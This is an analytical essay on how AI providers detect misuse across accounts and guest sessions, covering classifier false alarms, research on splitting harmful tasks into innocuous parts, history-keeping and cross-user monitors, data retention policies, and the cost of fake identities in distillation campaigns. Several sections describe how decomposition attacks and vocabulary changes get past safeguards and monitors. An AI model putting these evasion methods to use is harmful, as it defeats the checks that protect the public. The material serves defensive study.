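The classifier wrongly flags only one ordinary conversation in a thousand, but there are so many ordinary conversations that these false alarms far outnumber the cases of misuse it catches. Security researchers have known about this problem since at least 2000, when Axelsson described it for systems that detect computer break-ins.

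Suppose everyone has an account and reviewers look only at users with three or more flags. If each conversation independently has the same chance p of being flagged, the chance that a user gets exactly k flags in 20 conversations is C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k conversations out of 20.

| Number of flags | Misuser (p = 0.3) | Ordinary user (p = 0.001) |
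|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7²⁰ = 0.0008 | 0.9802 |
| 1 | 20 × 0.3 × 0.7¹⁹ = 0.0068 | 0.0196 |
| 2 | 190 × 0.3² × 0.7¹⁸ = 0.0278 | 0.0002 |
| 3 or more | 0.9645 | 0.0000011 |

Reviewers catch the misuser with a probability of about 0.9645. They also review, on average, 9,999 × 0.0000011 ≈ 0.011 of the 9,999 ordinary users. So about 99 percent of the people they review are misusers, since 0.9645 ÷ (0.9645 + 0.011) ≈ 0.99.

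If the same person uses the service as a guest and the provider can't link the visits, the 20 conversations look like 20 visitors with at most one flag each, so none reaches three. A cookie links the visits for as long as it lasts. If the misuser clears it after every five conversations, each group of five has a 16 percent chance of containing three or more flags. The chance that at least one of the four groups does is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 51 percent. If the misuser clears it after every two conversations, no group can reach three flags.

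Without linking, reviewers could still find the misuser by reading all 206 flagged conversations, provided that one of the six correctly flagged ones convinced them. Linking mainly saves them from reading the 200 flagged by mistake. This matters more as a service grows, since 100 million users like these would produce about 2 million false flags.

### When false alarms fall on the same people

The 99 percent figure assumes that an ordinary user's false flags are independent of each other, which is probably wrong. Classifiers make mistakes about particular subjects, and people return to the same subjects, so a user who has been falsely flagged once is more likely to be falsely flagged again.

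Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged several such subjects: programming questions related to security, requests for advice on CVs, and the combat statistics of characters in Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy role-playing game. Someone who runs a weekly game could be wrongly flagged many times for asking about combat statistics.

Suppose that 50 of the 9,999 ordinary users are security researchers and crime novelists, and that the classifier flags 10 percent of their conversations. At 20 conversations each, they produce 50 × 20 × 0.1 = 100 false flags. Suppose also that the remaining ordinary users produce another 100 in total, so the classifier's overall error rate stays at 0.1 percent.

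Each researcher or novelist now has a 32 percent chance of collecting three or more flags. About 16 of them are reviewed along with the misuser, so the share of reviewed people who are misusers falls from 99 percent to about 6 percent. Requiring six flags raises that share to about 50 percent, but reviewers then catch the misuser only 58 percent of the time.

Linking is still useful here, because reading the histories of about 17 people is less work than judging 206 conversations without context. A history can also clear someone. A reviewer may worry about a scene involving a poisoning, but probably won't after seeing thirty chapters of the same novel. Automatically banning people after three flags would be much worse, since nearly all of those banned would be innocent. Anthropic doesn't ban people automatically based on Clio's groupings alone.

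### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

In the cases discussed so far, each harmful conversation contained something the classifier could detect. Some people instead split a harmful task into parts that each look ordinary, then combine the answers themselves.

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested whether someone could misuse a strong model that refuses harmful requests by pairing it with a weaker model that doesn't. One task was to write working programs that contained a deliberate security hole. The strong model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote secure code, and the weak model, Llama 2 70B, added the flaw. The pair succeeded 43 percent of the time, while neither model exceeded about 3 percent alone. GPT-4, rather than human experts, judged the results, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is large.

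In this test, linking the requests would not have helped Anthropic detect the misuse. Claude received only requests for secure code, so even a complete record of the account would have looked like ordinary programming work. The harmful step took place on a model that anyone can download. Accounts can help a provider detect a split task only if the parts it receives look suspicious together.

Brown and colleagues' 2025 benchmark used harder questions. The researchers generated 4,800 candidates and kept 50 biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weaker models got wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3 percent of these correctly when asked directly. The figure rose to 50.6 percent when a small model broke each question into milder ones and combined GPT-5's replies. The questions were multiple choice, so some of the correct answers may have been guesses.

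Splitting a task can also make it more likely to succeed. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, made 1,080 attempts at two harmful tasks, using nine models and three ways of delivering the same parts:

| How the parts reached the model | Average success |
|---|---|
| All in one message | 18.7% |
| One after another in the same conversation | 26.0% |
| Each in a new conversation | 37.4% |

Models refused less often when they saw less of the task, though this didn't hold for every model. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if it produced at least half of the components on their list.

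### Detectors that keep a history

The obvious defence is to keep a record of what each user has asked. The simplest version gives a classifier the user's most recent messages, but a long run of harmless questions displaces the older ones. Brown and colleagues instead kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, whatever their age, and had a second model assess them together.

The measure was AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Keeping the record raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller one. Users who mixed their harmful requests with many innocent ones could still make the detector much less accurate.

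Isak and Dressman's system, Magnet, tracks what a user has obtained instead of how suspicious the requests sounded. It works like a checklist:

1. Experts list the components that a particular kind of attack needs.
2. After each conversation, a language model marks which components the assistant's answers supplied.
3. The system adds the new marks to the user's earlier ones. A second copy of the same component changes nothing.
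4. When a user has collected enough of the components for one attack, the system flags the account.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with a judge that read each conversation separately. The judge caught 44.6 percent of attacks, a detector that considered each user's 20 most suspicious messages together caught 72.0 percent, and Magnet caught 75.0 percent. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison and explains that linking sessions is unnecessary if a judge that sees one session at a time already catches every attack.

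A little under half of these attacks were detectable without any linking, and knowing which conversations belonged together revealed about another 30 percent. A quarter went undetected even with a full record. The researchers had deliberately split up these attacks, so linking would presumably add less across misuse in general.

About 95 percent of the users Magnet flagged were attackers, but attacks were far more common in the test than in real life. If half of the 336 test scenarios were attacks, that accuracy means about 6 false alarms among 168 harmless users, or 3.6 percent. Among 10,000 users with one misuser, the same rate would flag about 360 innocent people. A web developer who builds login pages and email tools might have several requests marked as suspicious over a year of honest work.

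Magnet also finds only attacks that experts have already described. Like the 2025 benchmark's detector, it assumes that each person keeps using one account.

### Finding patterns without knowing who asked

A provider can also look for similar requests across all of its traffic. Anthropic built Clio to do this, so that it could study how people use Claude without employees reading their chats. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Clio then groups summaries on similar topics, and another model gives each group a title. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio sorted 94 percent into the right category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

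This is how Anthropic found the spam network. No individual conversation broke its rules, but many accounts were asking for keywords on the same topic. It also found a large group of sexually explicit role-plays that used the same complicated prompt, and some accounts reselling access to Claude.

Clio could find groups like these in guests' conversations too, since it compares what people wrote. But after Clio found the spam, Anthropic's staff investigated the accounts behind it, concluded that they were coordinated, and removed them. With guests, it would be hard to tell whether 60 similar chats came from one spammer or from 60 students with the same homework. The provider could block the prompt for everyone, but it would have no account to ban.

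Even Clio's privacy protections use accounts. In ordinary use, it discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations, so that a summary can't describe one identifiable person. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on how such summaries can leak private information, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a group too small to keep. Without accounts, one guest's many conversations could appear to come from many people and pass this test.

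Anthropic turns off the minimum group size when it uses Clio for safety investigations, and lets a few staff trace the results to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't identify rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Grouping is therefore better suited to detecting spam than to detecting someone planning one attack.

### Searching in real time

Clio analyses conversations afterwards, so it can't stop an attack in progress. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster system, which the researchers built after looking at real cases. In one, attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty targets around the world. They divided the work into small tasks that looked like ordinary security checks. Anthropic uncovered the operation by piecing together evidence from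 separate sessions.

Their monitor scores each new request for suspiciousness and groups it with similar requests from other users. When a group collects enough mildly suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to block the newest request. Most requests never reach this step, so the monitor adds almost no delay to about 99 percent of traffic.

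The researchers hid simulated attacks in harmless traffic and compared their monitor with one that saw a single conversation at a time.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Grouping across users | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
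| 100 | Grouping across users | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Grouping helped in both settings, but both monitors did worse when attacks were rarer. The earlier example had about 10,000 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Blocking 1.47 percent of the harmless ones would interrupt about 2,900 conversations for a 66 percent chance of stopping one attacker. A real provider would need far fewer false alarms and would probably catch fewer attackers as a result.

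Six testers spent two months trying to defeat the monitor. It caught the split tasks it was designed to detect. Unexpectedly, it also caught repeated attempts to trick the model, because testers reused variations of the same trick even after switching accounts. People who reuse a trick therefore leave a link between their requests that doesn't depend on a login. But testers could delay detection by changing the vocabulary of a task, which scattered its parts across different groups.

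### When the requests are the same

In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to detect split tasks without any information about users, not even a network address. They trained a model to place the parts of one harmful goal close together even when the parts seemed unrelated. To reduce false alarms, a second model recognised near-repeats of requests the system had already judged. TwinGate interrupted about 77 percent of harmful tasks while blocking fewer than 0.2 percent of harmless requests. On average, it stepped in around the third part of a task.

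That result didn't hold up in a harder test. If it had, accounts would be almost unnecessary for detecting split tasks. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), published a few months later by the same lead author, included in its harmless traffic 11,393 requests for exactly the same pieces of code that the attackers needed. At the settings the researchers had chosen in advance, TwinGate stopped no attacks. When they made it strict without blocking most of the people with matching requests, it blocked between 43 and 63 percent of unrelated ordinary traffic.

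Better software can't fix this, as a small example shows. Suppose an attack needs three pieces of code, and nine honest people ask for each piece on the same day as the attacker. The provider has never seen any of these visitors before. Blocking one piece is enough to stop the attack, but the provider can't tell which of the ten requests for it is the attacker's, so it has to block all ten and turn away nine honest people. If it does this on half of all days, chosen at random, it stops half of the attacks and turns away an average of 4.5 honest people a day.

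Sun and colleagues prove that no detector can do better under these conditions. If the attacker gets one try at each piece, the lowest possible success rate is

1 − B ÷ D

where B is the average number of honest requests blocked and D is the number the provider would have to block to stop the attack for certain. Here D is 9, so blocking 4.5 gives a success rate of 50 percent. Reading the requests more carefully doesn't help, because the difference lies in what people do with the answers afterwards.

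The result changes if the provider can recognise honest users. When the honest people who wanted a piece of code kept returning under a stable label, requests from strangers stood out, and the provider could stop every attack by refusing about 0.8 percent of the matching honest requests. When it recognised no one, it had to refuse 17.5 percent. Accounts can therefore help catch an attacker who doesn't have one. A large guest mode removes some of this advantage because many honest requests then also come from strangers.

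The drawback is that newcomers come under suspicion, much like the newcomers who owe dues in Friedman and Resnick's game. The advantage also fades if attackers can try again after a refusal. Even when honest users were recognisable, attackers succeeded 37 percent of the time with two tries at each piece and 92 percent with sixteen.

The researchers then tested ten detection policies on 91 programming tasks. Each policy was allowed to refuse at most 1 percent of the matching honest requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated ones. None reliably stopped the attacks within those limits. On kinds of task that the detectors hadn't seen before, at least 99 percent of attacks succeeded on the first attempt.

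This is close to a worst case. Sun and colleagues had to make up the pattern of honest traffic because public data doesn't show who combines answers from several identities. When fewer honest people wanted the same code, one detector held the attackers' success rate to about 40 percent on the first attempt, though that rate rose to 84 percent by the fifth. Anonymity hides someone best when other people are asking for the same thing. Unusual requests stand out, and a provider may be able to link several of them without an account.

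Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider needs more than the text of requests, such as a reliable way to link users or a barrier to creating each new identity. Their options include privacy-preserving credentials. A pseudonym that lasts a month would let the provider link one user's requests over that month without knowing the user's name.

### What providers do for their business customers

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently changed how they monitor businesses that don't want their data stored. Under zero data retention, a provider deletes each prompt and answer once it has handled the request. It can check each request as it arrives but can't compare it with earlier ones.

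On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days when these businesses use its most capable models. The reason, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is that some attacks only become visible across many requests. Someone might send hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through, and larger operations such as espionage or extortion may only show up over a longer period. Anthropic extended the rule to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

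Many companies in regulated industries found this hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which a business can store the records in its own cloud account. Anthropic's software searches a moving window of recent activity for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords, and sends any warning to the business's staff. Some businesses can keep zero data retention on certain models until this arrangement is ready.

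OpenAI's earlier safety checks for customers with zero data retention judged every interaction separately, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Its new system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI receives only a narrow safety signal, not the conversation itself. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer, with written notice, if it needs to investigate a severe risk.

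Anthropic's rule is fairly good evidence that the company considers linking important, because it risked annoying large customers by adopting the rule. But neither company has published how many cases these systems catch, so outsiders can't tell how much difference they make.

These systems also have an advantage over guest access, because the provider already knows which business sent each request and only has to arrange for someone to keep the text. With guests, the provider may have the text but often has no dependable way to tell which chats belong together.

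### How guest limits shrink the problem

Limits on guest access rule out some of the misuse that is hardest to detect one conversation at a time. The attackers in the espionage case used a coding agent that could carry out long tasks. Isak and Dressman's test agents could send emails, search the web, fetch pages, save files and start a server. A ChatGPT guest can hold only one chat at a time and can't upload documents, so they would have to do many of these steps by hand. That slows down a large operation and gives providers less reason to worry about being unable to link guests' visits.

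Limiting the length of conversations is less clearly useful. It leaves less room for someone to start with innocent questions and move gradually towards forbidden ones, and it does little harm to detection. In the 2026 tests by Brown and colleagues, the monitor flagged more harmful requests as conversations grew, but only up to a length of between 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. However, a person who reaches the limit can open a new chat. A short limit could therefore push a determined user towards putting each part of a task in a new conversation, the method that succeeded most often in Isak and Dressman's attempts.

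Giving guests a weaker model helps prevent misuse for some tasks but not others. When Jones and colleagues replaced Claude 3 Opus with Haiku, the smallest model in the same family, the success rate with Llama 2 70B fell only from 43 to 39 percent. The programs in that test were at the level of an advanced university class, which Haiku could manage. Brown and colleagues used much harder security problems in their monitoring experiments. The openly available model gpt-oss-120b solved none of them alone, but solved between 37 and 40 percent when it could pass parts of the work to the stronger GPT-5.2. Withholding GPT-5.2 from guests would have prevented that gain.

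None of these limits would do much about the fake job applicants, who could ask for each cover letter in a new chat.

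## Whether usage limits and bans hold when identities are cheap

The detectors that keep a history mostly assume that each person stays on one account. But someone who reaches a limit or loses an account has an obvious reason to open another. Whether this gets around the provider's limits and bans depends on how difficult or expensive it is to get a new identity, how many the person needs, and whether the provider can tell that they belong to the same person.

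### What a limit or a ban attaches to

A provider that allows ten messages a day has to decide which identifier to count them against. The options differ in how easily a misuser can replace them and how many innocent people they affect.

| Identifier | Cost of a fresh one | Innocent people a limit or ban can hit |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie | Nothing | People who share a computer, as in a library |
| IP address | Little or nothing | Everyone in the same office or school or on the same mobile network; VPN and Tor users |
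| Device traits | From nothing, if software disguises them, to the price of a device | Owners of identical devices, such as a school's laptops |
| Account with an email address | Almost nothing | People who share a login; the owner of a stolen account |
| Phone number | A few cents to about $5 | People who share a phone or inherit a recycled number |
| Payment card | Little for a virtual card, plus the price of any subscription | Families and small firms that share a card |
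| Government ID | Uncertain; it takes another person's identity | People whose documents someone has stolen |

Once a guest clears the cookie, the network address is often the best identifier the provider has left, but many people may share it. Giotsas and Fayed explain in *One IP address, many users* that internet providers ran short of the older type of address, of which only about 4.3 billion exist. Many therefore put hundreds or even thousands of customers behind a single address, usually without the customers knowing. Cloudflare also gives employees on a company VPN and residents of an apartment building as examples of people who share an address.

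Giotsas and Fayed, who studied Cloudflare's traffic, found that websites limited requests from these shared addresses three times as often as requests from other addresses. Yet bots made up less of the traffic from shared addresses, on average 7 percent compared with 13.1 percent. The websites were probably reacting to volume, since a thousand people sharing an address send more requests than one household. Sharing is heaviest in Africa and parts of Asia, because North America and Europe received the largest blocks of addresses decades ago. A guest limit based on addresses is therefore likely to be strictest for people in poorer countries.

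If a guest mode allows 10 messages a day per address and 500 pupils at a school share one address, they get one message a day for every 50 pupils. If the provider raises the limit to 5,000 because it knows the address is shared, each pupil can send 10, but a single pupil with a script could use all 5,000. Giotsas and Fayed built a classifier that distinguished shared addresses from ordinary ones with 98 percent accuracy. It could help a provider decide which addresses to treat more leniently, but it couldn't identify the pupil running the script.

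VPN and Tor users share addresses by choice. If a provider blocks a busy VPN address because one person misused the service, it also shuts out people who wanted privacy for a medical question. The person who caused the block can switch to another address in a moment.

### The cost of getting past a limit

Suppose someone wants V responses and the provider allows L responses per identity. That person needs V ÷ L identities. If each identity costs p, the total bill is

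p × V ÷ L

A scammer who wants 10,000 emails from a service that allows 100 per account needs 100 accounts. At 25 cents each, they cost $25. The provider could raise that cost to $50 by halving the limit or by doing something that doubles the price of an account.

Bans also affect L. If the provider usually catches and bans a misused account after 50 responses, the official limit of 100 hardly matters, and the scammer needs 200 accounts instead of 100.

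The provider can't keep lowering the limit, because honest users run into it too, and most of them won't buy a second identity. Limits work best against misuse that takes far more responses than ordinary use. They don't stop someone who wants a single dangerous answer (V = 1).

### The distillation campaigns

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, can require an enormous volume of answers. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

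In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The developers distilling Claude mostly reached it through proxy services, which resell access to American models. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

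The campaigns grew after Anthropic published this account in February. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. For some of the newer campaigns, Anthropic gives enough detail to work out roughly how hard the operators used each account:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
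| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai), over ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

A daily limit might have constrained Alibaba and Zhipu, but it would have been useless against Moonshot, whose accounts averaged about six exchanges a day. Many honest people use Claude more than that, so any limit low enough to hinder Moonshot would have made Claude unusable for them.

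### What the identities would cost

Many platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account. People who want fake accounts can pay vendors with banks of SIM cards to receive these codes for them. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks the daily price per code in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price over the year to July 2025 was $0.08 for a Russian phone number, $0.10 for a British one and $0.26 for an American one. Australian numbers averaged $3.24 and Japanese numbers $4.93, in countries where SIM cards cost more and photo ID rules apply. These averages cover many kinds of platform, so the price of a number for an AI assistant account could be higher or lower.

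When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts with purchased phone numbers, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large vendor and over 90 percent with another, largely because of the type of number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but many platforms recognise and reject them. A number on a physical SIM card looks much like an ordinary customer's. If buyers also pay for failed attempts, a 21 percent success rate raises the price of a working American number from $0.26 to about $1.24.

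Prices for ID-verified accounts are much harder to find. *SecuritySnack*, a survey of account sellers by the security company DomainTools, describes a shop offering TikTok accounts that had already passed China's real-name check. Another shop sold Google Ads accounts with a high trust rating for between £5 and €300. The table uses €300 as a rough proxy for the price of an ID-verified account with an AI company. The guest rows assume 10 responses per identity, and the price of a fresh network address is invented.

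| Kind of identity | Number needed for 16 million responses | Price of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest, counted by cookie | 1.6 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Guest, counted by network address | 1.6 million | $0.001 | $1,600 |
| Account with a British number | 24,000 | $0.10 | $2,400 |
| Account with an American number | 24,000 | $0.26 | $6,240 |
| The same, if 21% of attempts work | 24,000 | $1.24 | About $30,000 |
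| Account with a Japanese number | 24,000 | $4.93 | About $118,000 |
| ID-verified account | 24,000 | €300 | €7.2 million |

For a company that trains large AI models, every total except the last is a minor expense. The responses would normally cost far more than the accounts. If each of the 16 million responses contained 1,000 tokens, the developers would owe $640,000 at Anthropic's current price for Fable 5.2's output. Phone checks add only about four hundredths of a cent per response. To add one cent per response, Anthropic would have to ban each account with an American number after 26 responses.

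If the provider required an ID check and let each person verify only one account, a buyer would need documents from as many as 24,000 people as well as the money. But the estimated cost depends heavily on the price per account. At £5 each, the total falls to £120,000, which a large company could easily pay.

Given the low guest totals, a limit on guests mainly controls casual overuse. The provider is protected from a large distillation campaign because the guest version isn't worth copying. The campaigns against Claude targeted its strongest generally available models, and guests usually get weaker ones.

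### Making phone numbers more expensive

Governments can raise the price of a fake account by regulating SIM cards, as the figures for Japan and Australia suggest. In April 2025 the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that vendors use. Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended sales of Russian numbers.

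The vendors kept selling numbers from other countries, though. A buyer who doesn't care where an account appears to come from will choose the cheapest country the provider accepts. The University of Cambridge researchers found that vendors keep millions of British and American verifications in stock, so an order for 24,000 would be easy to fill. An AI company could refuse numbers from countries where they are cheap, but that would also turn away the honest people who live there.

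### When a campaign needs fewer answers

Some distillation takes far fewer than 16 million responses. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. At 670 answers per account, 5,000 answers would take eight accounts, and the American phone numbers to register them would cost about $2. Eight ID-verified accounts would cost only €2,400, at €300 each.

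Google has reported an attack that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. At the same number of queries per account, that would take about 150 accounts. Anthropic's research also found that distillation can improve a model substantially with fewer exchanges than these campaigns gathered. Limits and identity checks are therefore better at stopping someone from copying a wide range of a model's abilities than from copying a single ability.

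### Bans and replacement accounts

Banning accounts one at a time did little to stop the campaigns. When Anthropic closed one, the proxy service replaced it. Alibaba had two main pools of accounts, and when Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts in the first, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. The banned accounts had used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections that looked like home internet, so each had cost little to set up.

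A ban can also harm the wrong person. Proxy services often use access keys stolen from companies, so if the AI provider shuts off a stolen key, the company's own software may stop working. That is still better for the company than leaving the thief with access, but the provider can't assume that every owner of a misused account is guilty.

Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of proxy accounts before it acts, so that it can close them together. This should disrupt the operator more than closing them one at a time, because replacing one account costs a few cents, while losing thousands at once interrupts the work unless the operator has a second pool ready, as Alibaba did. However, the operator keeps collecting answers while the provider investigates.

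Anthropic may also ask for identification when it sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country. Accounts that don't pass lose access. This burdens honest users less than an ID check for everyone, since most of them are never asked. A proxy service, however, may need a real person's passport to keep using a 26-cent account.

None of this helps much when the answers come from genuine users. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors, which had got them from apps and routing services that people used to reach the model. Anthropic also believes that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company to collect such conversations. A buyer of transcripts doesn't need any accounts, and the users who produced them may each have stayed well within their limits.

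### What gave the campaigns away

Requiring accounts did not prevent the campaigns, but it helped Anthropic notice and trace them. Accounts linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods, sent requests in identical patterns and coordinated their timing. Anthropic traced some of these accounts to individual researchers through request metadata, the technical information sent with a prompt. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

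MiniMax was identified partly by the timing of its requests. They matched its public plans for new products, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot was harder to detect because it used several types of account and several ways of reaching Claude.

Only some of these clues would exist if the same requests came from people who hadn't signed in:

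| Clue | Would it exist for guests? |
|---|---|
| Thousands of variations on one prompt | Yes |
| Coordinated timing | Yes, though many honest people are also online at the same hours |
| Network addresses and headers | Yes, though a proxy can replace or hide them |
| Shared payment methods | No |
| Registration details, such as similar email addresses | No |
| A new account that immediately uses its full allowance | No, because nearly every guest looks new |
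| Much heavier use than a subscription normally gets | No |

The first clue is probably the most useful. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which seems harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times. A provider could find such prompts in guest traffic by comparing their text, as with the spam found using Clio, but it would have no payment records to show that one operation sent them.

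Anthropic doesn't explain what the metadata contained. Guests might leave the same trace if it was information about the user's computer or network, but not if it came from account details. The published cases are also only the ones Anthropic caught, so groups of accounts may be detectable less often than those cases suggest. An operator who paid for every account separately and spread out the requests might not appear in Anthropic's figures.

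### What the US agencies advised

In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI supported the companies' accusations in a joint advisory. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of these six companies' strategy, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

Much of the agencies' advice depends on accounts. They tell American companies to look for new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and for subscriptions that generate far more traffic than one customer would. The agencies say the Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also want AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see, since a campaign can look small to each one alone.

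Another recommendation is that providers subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation, to make the answers less useful for training. Unlike a ban, this doesn't alert the operator that it needs new accounts. However, a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it, and so would have no reason to appeal.

Later that month OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that had begun by early July. The operators manipulated conversations to make OpenAI's models reveal their protected reasoning, which users don't normally see. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that it offered no hard evidence for this. Publishing the evidence could teach the operators what to hide next time, but without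 it outsiders have to trust OpenAI's account.

### How much distillation explains

People disagree about how much these campaigns contributed to Chinese AI. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also mattered. In July talks, according to AsiaOne, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment.

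Outside commentators are also divided. Just Security argues that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. An analyst quoted by DW credited one Chinese model's success largely to talent, infrastructure and resources. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, agreed that the campaigns were serious but argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up over time.

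The agencies' advisory isn't decisive evidence, partly because some of its details are inconsistent. It lists models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The number of exchanges isn't decisive either. Anthropic can count the answers a company collected, but to judge how much they helped, an outsider would need to know how well the company's model would have performed without them.

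Better evidence comes from a delay at Z.AI after copying became harder. In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the company had missed its target for releasing GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If that is right, Z.AI relied on distillation enough for the safeguards to contribute to a delay, but it still released another new model, GLM-5.4, that same month. New American restrictions on overseas computing power, in force since 19 November, will make it harder to separate the causes of any later delays.

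The report doesn't show that account limits or bans caused the slowdown. Claude now summarises its reasoning before users see it, which makes the text less useful for training, and classifiers block requests that look like distillation. Neither measure depends on making accounts hard to get. When Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, Anthropic found that the model's safeguards spoiled the attempt. Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and a rival's model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker.

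Moonshot reportedly did something similar, copying Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). A provider that makes its accounts expensive may therefore send a campaign to whichever company has a good enough model and cheaper identities. If the companies share what they find, they can compare payment details and registration records as well as prompts and network addresses. For guest traffic, they would have only the prompts, the addresses and whatever the browser revealed.

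## What attribution adds to investigations and enforcement

When a provider closes a group of accounts, it often knows that they belong together without knowing who runs them. In the distillation cases, Anthropic also named the companies it held responsible. The argument over logins depends partly on whether identifying who is responsible prevents harm or helps remedy it. People may decide not to misuse a service if they know the company can identify them. Other companies may be able to remove the same person or group from their own platforms. Police may reach a dangerous person before they harm anyone, or victims may get evidence afterwards.

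Preventing an attack through the police takes several steps, and knowing who the user is helps with only one of them. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people tell a chatbot about an attack they are planning. The provider notices half of them and reports 40 percent of those to the police. The police find the right person in 90 percent of the reported cases if the user had an account, but in 30 percent if the police have only a guest's network address. They arrive in time in half of the cases where they find the right person.

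| | Provider reports 40% of the people it notices | Provider reports 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Account holders | 9 attacks prevented | 18 |
| Guests | 3 attacks prevented | 6 |

The first figure is 100 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 9. Accounts triple the number of attacks prevented, but only because the other steps sometimes work. If the provider never reports anyone, having every user's passport on file prevents no attacks in this way.

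### What the Russian and Iranian operators gave away

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned, one from Russia and one from Iran.

The Russian group ran a fake research organisation called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that it recruited people in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. They used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

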